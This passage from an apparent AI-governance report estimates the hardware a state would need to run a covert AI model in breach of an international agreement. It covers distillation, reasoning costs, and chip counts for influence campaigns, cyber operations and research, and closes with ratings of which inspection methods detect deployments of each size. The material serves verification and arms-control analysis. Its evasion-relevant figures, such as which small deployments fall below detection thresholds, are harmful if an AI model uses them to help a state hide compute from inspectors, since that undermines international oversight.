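An analyst who combines these trends can easily overestimate what an owner could save, because the gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, partial use of the model and better training data. Suppose an analyst replaces the teacher, which needs 2,500 chips, with the student, which needs 750, and then divides by three to allow for a year of algorithmic progress. The result, 250 chips, counts some of the saving from switching to the student twice.

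Applying a year of progress directly to the teacher's 2,500 chips gives about 830, close to the student's 750. The two calculations are better seen as alternative estimates of the same improvement. To combine them, an analyst would first have to remove distillation's contribution from the trend, and none of these studies provides the figures to do that.

The same problem arises with systems that send easy questions to small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day in which a router divided 80 million questions among four small models and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. A router that chose correctly 80 percent of the time used 62 percent less computation than sending every question to the large model. That is close to the 63 percent saving in the earlier example, where the teacher handled a tenth of the tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the smaller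 models, so it also overlaps with the saving from distillation. The simulation covered only single questions, and an agent's long tasks are harder to divide.

The trends also mostly describe new models overtaking old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a company changed the price of an existing closed model. Companies' costs may have fallen without their customers noticing, but a covert owner who kept running the same teacher for years would miss most of the published gains. To get them, the owner would have to train or distill new models.

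### What a covert user could have

Most of the software is free. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared three widely used open programs for running models and found that the choice among them changed accuracy per watt by only 3 to 12 percent. Developers also publish quantized versions of their models and describe their methods in detail. A state can download all of this without revealing what it plans to run, so verifiers should assume that a covert owner can use nearly every published software technique soon after it appears.

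An owner can quantize a finished model, or train a drafter for it, with fairly little compute. But the developer normally decides before training whether the model will run only part of itself for each token and whether it will use a compressed cache. If the teacher lacks these features, the owner might have to distill it into a model that has them.

Running a particular model efficiently on a particular chip also depends on engineers who can tune the software. The AMD engineers who made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast knew their company's hardware better than any outsider could. Public software works best with public models, so a covert model with an unusual design would need its own tuning. The owner would have to find specialists to do this, and each would be another person who knew about the model.

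A covert owner can use larger batches when the deployment is larger. Ten thousand agents provide plenty of simultaneous requests. Sixty agents running the teacher at 50 tokens per second would need at least 41 chips to read the parameters quickly enough. Each chip would produce about 73 tokens per second, compared with 1,000 in the 500-chip example. This is very inefficient, but it would hardly help inspectors, because 41 chips draw only about 60 kilowatts.

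Dividing a large deployment between sites similarly increases the number of chips needed. If 20 sites each ran 500 agents on their own copy of the teacher, each site would need at least 41 chips, so the total would be at least 820 chips, compared with 500 for an undivided deployment. The student fits on one chip, so the owner could divide its deployment with almost no loss of efficiency.

Of the efficiency gains, a covert owner is least likely to have those from new chips. Makers can count the chips, governments can restrict their export, and an agreement might require their owners to register them. An owner who could not buy more would miss the annual improvement in hardware. If performance per dollar rose 30 percent a year, a competitor spending the same amount five years later would get 3.7 times as much performance. Consumer hardware is a poor substitute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found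 that data-center chips were 1.4 to 7.4 times as efficient as Apple's M4 Max when running the same models one question at a time, and batching would widen the gap.

The chips an owner already has will also fail over time. If 5 percent failed each year and the owner could not replace them, a stock of 2,500 would fall to about 2,140 after three years and 1,930 after five. The true failure rate might be higher, especially without the manufacturer's support, and one failed chip can put a whole server out of use until someone repairs it.

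Even so, software would probably improve faster than the hardware decayed. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' confidence interval, the computation needed for a fixed test score would fall 3.4-fold in three years, while the owner lost 14 percent of the chips. At threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold. These projections assume that progress continues at the rate of 2024 and 2025, and that it applies to the owner's work as well as to tests. They fit mathematics and programming better than work that depends on a large store of facts. The owner would also have to keep training new models on a shrinking stock of chips, though 1,000 chips would complete the smaller distillation runs described earlier in little more than a day.

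## Why hard tasks consume more computation

Reducing the computation per token reduces the hardware a covert owner needs only if the number of tokens stays the same. A state that broke an agreement to get a powerful model would probably want it for problems that weaker models cannot solve, and models now solve such problems mainly by processing more tokens.

Test-time compute is the extra computation a model uses on a task while it runs. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt the task many times so that the owner can keep the best result. The owner can also divide the task among many agents working at once.

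### Tokens, attempts and computation per token

The amount of computation a task takes is a simple product:

computation per task = tokens per attempt × attempts × computation per token

The tokens here are those the model writes or reads for the first time, not text already in the KV cache.

Suppose the teacher finishes a task in one attempt of 100,000 tokens. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, this takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 100 seconds of one H100's time at the useful rate assumed earlier. The student takes 30 seconds of chip time for the same number of tokens. It therefore uses less computation than the teacher only if it needs fewer than about 333,000 tokens, 3.3 times the teacher's number. At a million tokens, it uses three times as much computation as the teacher.

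The student still needs less memory, so it fits on one chip, while the teacher realistically needs 32. An owner with a single hard problem and no deadline could let the student write a million tokens at 50 per second, which takes about five and a half hours. Extra tokens require more chip-hours, but they require more chips only if the owner has many tasks to finish in a limited time. Separate attempts can run side by side on more chips, but the steps in a single chain of reasoning can't, because each token depends on the ones before it.

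Longer reasoning does not always help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested an agent on five software repairs at several levels of reasoning effort. On four of the five, the agent nearly always succeeded whatever the effort, so extra reasoning could add little. The main exception among those four came when the agent had to fix a bug from the original, unedited report, where it succeeded 47 percent of the time at low effort and 99 percent at high effort. Across ten better-structured descriptions of the same bug, it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, so clear instructions helped about as much as extra reasoning.

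### How many attempts a weaker model needs

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To reach a chance s of at least one success, the owner needs

k = ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − p) attempts.

An owner who stops at the first success needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts until success | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
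|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

If the student and teacher use the same number of tokens per attempt, the student needs less computation per success as long as its success rate is more than 30 percent of the teacher's. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, the student's success rate was well below that threshold, so it would need about 2.3 times as much computation per success as the teacher.

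A model's average test score cannot simply replace p, because a student that scores 50 percent might solve every problem half the time, or it might always solve half the problems and never the rest. More attempts would help only in the first case. Even after distillation, the largest student in *Solving Without Stopping* solved only 70 percent of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in repeated attempts.

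The calculation also assumes that the owner can recognize a correct answer. Software can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run tests on a repaired program. One success among 29 attempts is enough when such a check exists, but otherwise an owner with 29 answers, three of them right, does not know which three to use.

When answers are short, the owner can run the model several times and choose the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 10 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time, extra attempts make the owner more likely to choose the wrong one. An intelligence assessment or a plan for an experiment has no short answer to count.

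An imperfect check causes more trouble for a weak model than for a strong one. Suppose the check accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

If f, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, is 1 percent, then about 99 percent of the accepted answers are correct for a model that succeeds half the time. For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about half the accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts it makes. If the teacher checked everything the student wrote, the saving in computation would disappear, because reading takes as much computation as writing.

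### What the best results cost

The price of reaching a given test score is falling, but the price of the best available result has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three tests of science, mathematics and software repair. Both trends can hold if, as in their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a 1 percent improvement takes 100 times as much of it. The new record then costs 10 times as much as the old one.

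They also estimated how much of the improvement came with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the record score rose 48 percent faster than the cost-adjusted scores of the best-value models. On the other two tests, the gap was only 12 to 14 percent. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test could match the score a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier. The data on records are thin, because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. Among the seven GPQA Diamond models alone, adjusting for price did not change the rate of improvement.

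The highest published costs come from ARC-AGI, a test of colored-grid puzzles. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle on the high-effort version of its o3 model, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Ord (2025) pointed out a few months later that the estimate for the low-effort version had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and inferred that the high-effort version had probably cost about $30,000 per puzzle.

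Record-setting models are unusual, so a better measure for most users would be the price of a completed task across the whole market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure this by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it writes to finish a fixed set of tests, then comparing models of equal capability over time. Three versions of the index gave annual changes of +36, +120 and −38 percent, but the 95 percent interval for each included zero.

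Zhu's main difficulty was that the token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he applied to all earlier months. The index therefore could not show whether a model's token use had changed since its release. He withdrew the per-task result in an earlier version because the data did not support it. He did find that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though it did not fall further in 2026. That figure is not enough to work out how much cheaper a finished task became.

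Models are easier to compare at a single date. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models at their highest effort. The flagship, Sol, scored 59 points on a broad index at $1.04 per task. The cheapest, Luna, scored 51 points at about one-fifth of the cost, even after counting all the tokens it used. However, an average over many tasks is weak evidence about the hardest ones, where the two models may differ most.

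Some developers are also reducing the number of tokens their models need. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims that Sol outperforms earlier and competing models with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the claim fits a wider pattern that became important in a dispute over whether long reasoning will remain costly.

### Ord, Epoch AI and the cost of long reasoning

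In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were getting better only because their developers were spending more. He used a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The chart showed how each agent's time horizon grew as it spent more on tokens.

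Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a person would take to do it. By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. The cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. For every agent charted, using more tokens eventually barely helped.

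Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs rise exponentially as agents take on longer tasks. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he had not plotted costs against release dates, and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high. A uniform error in GPT-5's price would change both hourly figures but not the 25-fold ratio between them.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that models now use more computation partly because they do more work. A model that uses ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long has not become less efficient. In a reply to the concern that automation will become unaffordable, Redwood estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon, the task length at which they succeed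 half the time, for about 3 percent of the human cost, and finds no increase in this share as models have improved.

That estimate weakens Ord's claim about hourly costs, especially since his highest figures depend on uncertain prices. It matters less to an inspector, who is looking for chips, not comparing their cost with wages. If the owner gives the same number of agents tasks that take ten times as many tokens, and wants as many tasks finished each month, the deployment needs about ten times as many chips, even if each task costs much less than human labor.

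Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's reasoning. Reinforcement learning lets a model solve new tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs, so the first users must pay for those outputs. But Epoch AI argues that this cost is temporary, because the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, if the fastest declines continue.

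Its main example is FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, because the newer model cost nearly three times as much per token. If the higher price reflects a larger model, computation fell by less than the token count did.

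Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about whether more training could replace long reasoning. Ord estimated from a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the chart, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's axis and that better training methods can change the result. It cites experiments, run at a much smaller scale, in which one method improved more than twice as fast as another. If Ord's estimate is close, a covert owner would need far more reinforcement learning in advance to avoid the computation that long reasoning requires.

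METR (2026) distinguishes two ways of comparing models, and the distinction explains much of the disagreement. An evaluator can compare the scores models reach on a large budget, or the lowest cost at which each model reaches a fixed score. Ord's argument is about the price of the best performance available at the time, and Ord has shown that costs rise steeply as a given model is pushed toward its limit. Epoch AI has good evidence that a level of performance gets cheaper once models have reached it, but this doesn't make the newest capabilities cheap. If a model never reaches the fixed score, no finite budget is enough, which may be the case for a small student on the teacher's hardest tasks.

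### A new capability and the same capability a year later

Later data support Epoch AI's view of older capabilities. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Epoch researchers Emberson and Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests. They accounted for both the number of tokens each model used and the price per token, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, scoring 81 percent cost $0.30 per question with a January 2025 model and $0.0004 with Luna less than 18 months later.

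Costs fell fastest for new capabilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of achieving a given score fell 66 percent a quarter when a model first reached it and 32 percent a quarter two years later, on average across five tests. If those rates held for a full year, the cost would fall about 75-fold and fivefold, respectively. The pattern was clear on only three of the tests.

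Prices may fall more than computation does. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that a company can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Prices could also rise even if each task took no more computation. Epoch AI expects that agents with long histories could soon cause a shortage of chips and make the best models more expensive to use.

The teacher would need a lot of computation to solve a new kind of problem for the first time, but a covert owner might not have to buy more chips to provide it. The 3,000 H100s that trained the teacher in three months could process about 7.8 trillion tokens with it in the following month, enough for 78,000 tasks of 100 million tokens each.

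The owner could also use this early period to reduce the computation that later work needs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that a developer uses within its own training program. If the teacher attempted 10,000 hard problems 100 times each, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, this would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s. If the owner can check the answers, it can train a student on the successful attempts, and the student might then solve similar problems in one or two attempts.

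How far the cost would fall is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks that models below some size are probably too small to be strong general agents, however they are distilled. It also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the published trends may overstate the savings on real work. Those trends also reflect many companies competing to find cheaper methods. A covert owner whose model was ahead of every public one could borrow those companies' techniques, but would have to work out alone how to make its newest abilities cheaper to run.

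The number of chips the owner needs depends on whether its workload grows as fast as its efficiency. If the computation needed for a fixed task falls fivefold in a year, the owner can do last year's work with a fifth of the chips. But if it moves on to tasks that need five times as much computation and wants to finish the same number each month, it needs as many chips as before.

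## How much inference strategic uses would need

Some strategic uses of a covert model would take a few dozen H100s, and others would take millions.

In the earlier example, each agent with a long history needs at least 0.37 of an H100 when running the teacher and 0.23 when running the student. On short texts, one H100 can process about 86 million tokens a day running the teacher, or 288 million running the student.

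### Influence campaigns

Puri estimated how much computing power several kinds of digital campaign would need, including disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He first measured how quickly capable models were shrinking, using the average scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, he took the models that beat a given average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

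The measure is rough. It can fall simply because people upload more small models. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 percent, so the trend describes models well below the frontier. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests without making them more useful.

Puri then looked for documented past campaigns, such as an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum, and listed the texts, images and recordings a model would have to produce to replicate each one. He measured how much computation each kind of output took on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and ran simulations that varied the size of the model and the amount of output. Large parts of the estimated ranges fell within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple chip. The capacity of ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and he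 found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. At 16-bit precision, ten V100s can do roughly as much arithmetic as one H100.

The simulations assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, whose ability to run such campaigns is still unproven. In one experiment Puri cites, Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. He notes that several open models of about 32 billion parameters or less have since overtaken it in a ranking based on users' preferences, though such a ranking is weak evidence about persuasion. He expects that models of this size will soon be able to run the campaigns, if they can't already.

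Puri based his campaigns on real ones, so his figures show what past efforts would have required. A state might attempt much more once text costs almost nothing. If it wanted 10 million individual exchanges a day, each taking 2,000 tokens of reading and writing, it would process 20 billion tokens a day, less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek's service processed in early 2025. That would take about 230 H100s with the teacher or about 70 with the student. An effort ten times that size would take only about 2,300 chips with the teacher, so an influence campaign would probably run out of willing readers long before it needed a large data center.

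### Cyber operations

Cyber operations take far more tokens per task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long series of steps. It has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Suppose that, of the 100 million tokens in an attempt, the agent writes 20 million and reads the other 80 million for the first time. Writing at 50 tokens per second, it would take about four and a half days. A state that made 1,000 such attempts a month would have about 154 agents running at once. They would need about 57 H100s with the teacher or 35 with the student. The 57 chips would draw about 86 kilowatts.

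This is probably a high estimate for 1,000 attempts. If the budget also counts text that the agent rereads from its cache, as many token counts do, only about one token in a hundred would be new in a workload like TraceLab's. But a weaker model could need many more attempts. If the student needed ten times as many attempts as the teacher, it would use about 350 chips, six times as many as the teacher.

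Either way, chips are unlikely to limit the owner. The 3,000 H100s that could have trained the teacher in three months could run more than 50,000 attempts of this length every month. The owner would run short of people to choose targets and decide what to do with the results long before it ran short of chips.

### Scientific and weapons research

Mathematics gives some idea of what research costs when it needs no laboratory. Epoch AI's FrontierMath attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős cost $300 per problem and more than $220,000 in total. If all that money had gone on renting H100s at $2 an hour, $300 would have paid for 150 chip-hours, enough for the teacher to process 540 million tokens, and $220,000 would have rented about 150 chips for a month. The true number was probably lower, since the price of a commercial model also includes the seller's profit.

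A state might instead want a permanent research staff of AI agents. A thousand agents working around the clock would need about 370 H100s running the teacher model, or 230 running the student. Nobody knows how much such a staff would achieve in fields that depend on experiments. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security officials, describes disagreement over whether AI will speed up science at all. Some researchers worry that better predictions from flawed theories could keep a field stuck, while Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25.

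Pruet and colleagues also leave open whether a country with ten times as much AI computing power as its adversary would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. If laboratory tests limit a program's pace, the first thousand agents might provide most of the benefit, and a rival with a million would gain little more. But if discoveries rise in proportion to tokens, a covert program with few agents would fall far behind. Harack and colleagues warn that this comparison matters less for a weapon that a state needs to develop only once.

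### Automated AI research

AI research is the use most likely to require enough hardware for others to detect a covert owner. Anthropic's roughly 30,000 concurrent agents suggest the scale at which a leading AI company works. Running that many agents on the teacher model would take about 7,500 H100s if their histories were short and at least 11,100 if they were long. With long histories, the student model would need at least 6,900. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, so a company could run 30,000 of them on fewer chips than this.

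The agents also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes more chips. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak performance can do about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in a day, around a thousandth of what Llama 3.1-405B took to train. This is enough for many small experiments, but some methods work only at large scale, and a project with few chips could not test those properly. Distillation does not reduce this part of the workload.

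### Economy-wide deployment

A state that wanted a covert model to raise output across its whole economy would need too much hardware to hide, even after any plausible efficiency gain. Ten million agents, one for every ten workers in a workforce of 100 million, would need 3.7 million H100s drawing about 5.6 gigawatts with the teacher, or 2.3 million drawing about 3.5 gigawatts with the student. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States had more than five million dedicated AI chips in early 2026. If software became a hundred times as efficient, the teacher would still need 37,000 chips, and millions of people would be using its output.

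Reading a whole population's messages would take much less hardware. If 100 million people each wrote 10,000 tokens a day, a model would have to read a trillion tokens a day, which would take about 11,600 chips with the teacher or 3,500 with the student. A state could also use a far smaller model to discard most of the messages first.

| Use | Assumed workload | H100s with teacher | H100s with student |
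|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaign | 10 million exchanges a day, 2,000 tokens each | 230 | 70 |
| Cyber operations | 1,000 attempts a month, 100 million tokens each | 57 | 35 |
| Scientific or weapons research | 1,000 agents working continuously | 370 | 230 |
| Automated AI research | 30,000 agents, without their experiments | 11,100 | 6,900 |
| Economy-wide deployment | 10 million agents | 3.7 million | 2.3 million |

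These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. The chips SemiAnalysis tested were sometimes far slower than the example assumes, and the owner's software would probably improve each year. Even a tenfold error would leave the first three uses below Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents and economy-wide deployment above it, though automated AI research could fall on either side.

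For the three smallest uses, distillation hardly changes what inspectors could see, because the teacher's deployment is already small. Distillation matters most for AI research, where using the student could reduce the number of chips the agents need from just above the threshold to below it, if the student could do the work.

### Whether efficiency favors the side with more chips

Whether a covert deployment would give its owner an advantage depends on other states' chips as well as the owner's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance by making that level cheaper. The performance effect lets everyone get more performance for the money they already spend.

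Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers who could easily afford $1,000 used the same improvements to build something better. Large investors therefore tend to reach each new capability first and stay ahead even as older capabilities spread, "absent a ceiling on absolute performance". Where there is such a ceiling, smaller developers can catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on one.

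Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training, but much of their argument also applies to inference. If a new method lets each chip run three times as many agents, a state with 100 million chips gains far more agents than a state with 500,000, and the ratio between their numbers of agents stays at 200 to one.

An agreement to limit AI changes this because its limits bind only the states that obey it. If it restricts the number of chips each party may run, compliant states can still adopt more efficient software, and their lead over a small hidden deployment stays about the same. If it restricts how capable a model may be, compliant states can use new methods to run permitted models more efficiently but not to build better ones. The covert owner can do both, so the performance effect now favors the smaller party.

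Epoch AI's formula for how extra training computation can make up for less inference gives a rough idea of how long the compliant side's advantage in inference chips would protect it. If the constant c is 1, a covert model's owner with 1/200 as many inference chips would need 200 times as much effective training computation to match the compliant side's output. If better algorithms tripled the owner's effective training computation every year while the compliant side's models stayed the same, the owner would close the gap in a little under five years.

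That calculation assumes that a large amount of ordinary work can replace a small amount of excellent work, which is true only for some tasks. Suppose a permitted model has a 1 percent chance of finding a software flaw in one attempt, while the covert model has a 50 percent chance. If the compliant side can make 200 attempts for each one the covert owner makes, it has an 87 percent chance of finding the flaw, so defenders with weaker models could still repair many flaws first. Extra attempts don't help if the permitted model has no chance of finding the flaw.

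A small lead can also bring a disproportionate advantage in direct contests, as Pilz and colleagues point out for zero-sum competition. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military operations that contain traps, which are moves that look good until someone plans far enough ahead to see why they fail. A side that can plan just past that point can set traps its opponent can't recognize, even if the opponent makes many more shallow plans.

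### A hidden project with 500,000 chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the most detailed attempt to compare a covert project's chips with everyone else's. It recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from about 2030 to 2040. In the branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development.

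The covert project has 0.25 percent of the world's chips and 0.5 percent of those used for AI research. According to the scenario's supporting analysis, China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Out of 200 million chips, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection, estimates that each of the largest AI companies had about half a million chips in early 2025. That many chips could run more than 1.3 million agents with long histories on the teacher, if they did nothing else. All the uses in the table except economy-wide deployment would fit on them many times over.

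Moving that many chips in secret is also realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Court documents and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. However, smuggled chips can end up with many different buyers, and a covert project would also have to gather enough of them and stay hidden from foreign intelligence services.

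The scenario's covert project would nevertheless need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario. One reader asked why it would take so long, since the open race was only about a year from superintelligence when the agreement paused it. The reply in the scenario's defense was that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it.

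The scenario's own numbers support a long delay. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, reports that the AI Futures Project expects ten times as much computing power to make AI research about five times as fast once AI has automated it. At that rate, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips would need about 40 years to make one year's progress. It would need less time if it could copy better algorithms from outside, which the scenario assumes it can.

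The plan lets the world's stock of chips grow but slows the development of new algorithms, because a covert project can use a published algorithm immediately, while chips stay where their owners put them. Forethought calculates that in the scenario the world's computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If a hidden stock of chips did not grow, its share of the world's computing power would fall to about a ten-thousandth of its original level by 2040.

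Forethought warns that if a government broke the agreement, the declared chips could themselves support a very fast burst of AI research, perhaps within weeks or even days. A violator with a large declared data center might therefore not need hidden chips if it could defeat the monitoring for a short time. Forethought leans toward pausing hardware growth instead and letting software improve slowly, but acknowledges that software is likely to leak to covert projects. It suggests strengthening security, favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on the chips a covert project would have.

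The covert project's small share of the world's chips is a serious handicap in a race to build better AI. But a state that already had a useful model and wanted only to run cyber operations would not have to wait ten years. Its share would matter much less than whether 57 chips were enough to run those operations.

### Would 100,000 hidden chips matter?

One reader of the scenario proposed that governments go further and dismantle the AI chip industry by destroying many existing chips and the machines and factories that produce more. Another commenter, apparently a member of the AI Futures Project, replied that this could help a smaller covert project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more chips, but it might gain a great deal if nobody else had any. The commenter added that by 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 or 100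 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

The critic was less worried about hidden projects, partly because governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories might not want to build dangerous AI in secret. The critic put the chance that espionage would expose such a project at more than 70 percent, and thought the other powers would then probably bomb it. The critic also believed most AI chips fail within about five years, which would badly damage a project that couldn't buy replacements.

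The last point is stronger for a long research effort than for a short deployment, because an owner with a finished model might need its chips for only a few months. The 70 percent figure is one person's guess, and the critic applied it to a project of around 100,000 chips, not to one with a few hundred. Another participant objected to the first point because each government would gain power from better AI than its rival's. Fear might lead both to agree to a lower limit without removing the temptation to exceed it.

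The two sides disagree mainly about how fast algorithms will improve on limited hardware. In the same discussion, one participant claimed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would keep a small project weak, but gave no evidence for the figure. Another asked what would happen if someone found a way to build superintelligence very efficiently. The American and Chinese governments could then each run many copies without the other knowing, whatever their agreement said. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements stop working once anyone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's computers, and treats this as a reason to make good use of the agreement within a few decades.

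### Gains that need factories

The critic's most important argument was that a covertly trained model, however capable, is only software. To turn it into military dominance, its owner would probably have to build robots, then use them to build better robots, more chips and large numbers of drones. This would take land, materials and power, and would stand out in a world without much advanced industry, so foreign governments could respond before the owner had finished. The critic made an exception for a superintelligence capable enough to build decisive weapons in a basement.

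This argument doesn't depend on the size of the model. Even if distillation produced a model that ran on a single chip, a drone factory would be just as large. If a state wants to win a conventional war or overtake its rivals economically, the construction that follows might be easier to detect than the inference.

It is weaker where advanced industry is already common. The critic pointed out that under Plan A the world would have huge data centers and an economy full of robots, so a covert model might need only to take control of machines that others had built. A state with a large defense industry could also use the model to improve drones it was already making, and satellite images would show no new factories.

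Other gains need no construction. Influence campaigns and cyber operations work through networks that already exist, and a better plan for a military operation may use only forces already in place. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made in a small data center might expose an adversary's secrets while remaining essentially impossible for that adversary to detect. They mention public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered it and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature.

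Research agents running on a few hundred chips could make a discovery of that kind. The discovery's owner might never build anything that a satellite could photograph, and rivals might not learn of it until the owner used it against them, and perhaps not even then.

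## What inspectors could still find

A covert owner might run a model on chips that inspectors do not know about, or on part of a declared data center that also does permitted work. Inspectors have to find hidden chips first. At a declared site, they already know where the chips are but would have difficulty finding out what each one is doing.

The table gives the size of several deployments from the earlier examples, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

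| Deployment | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 60 agents with short texts, student | 1 | 1.5 kW |
| 1,000 cyber attempts a month, teacher | 57 | 86 kW |
| 10,000 agents writing short texts | 150 (student) to 500 (teacher) | 0.23 to 0.75 MW |
| 10,000 agents with long histories | 2,300 to 3,700 | 3.5 to 5.6 MW |
| 30,000 research agents with long histories | 6,900 to 11,100 | 10 to 17 MW |
| Covert project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 750 MW |

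For scale, Epoch AI put the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The covert project in the last row would draw four fifths as much if it occupied a single site.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed ratings of detection methods by size. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft treaty that would cap AI training and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring. It rates each method twice, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other states checking that government. The second rating matters more here because a state running a covert model would not search for it honestly.

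| Method, as used by other states | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain tracking | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Physical inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
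| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Whistleblower programs | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Firmware that reports a chip's location | – | – | – | somewhat | somewhat |

Scher and colleagues rate no method as useful for finding a single chip. Their ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested them against a real covert deployment.

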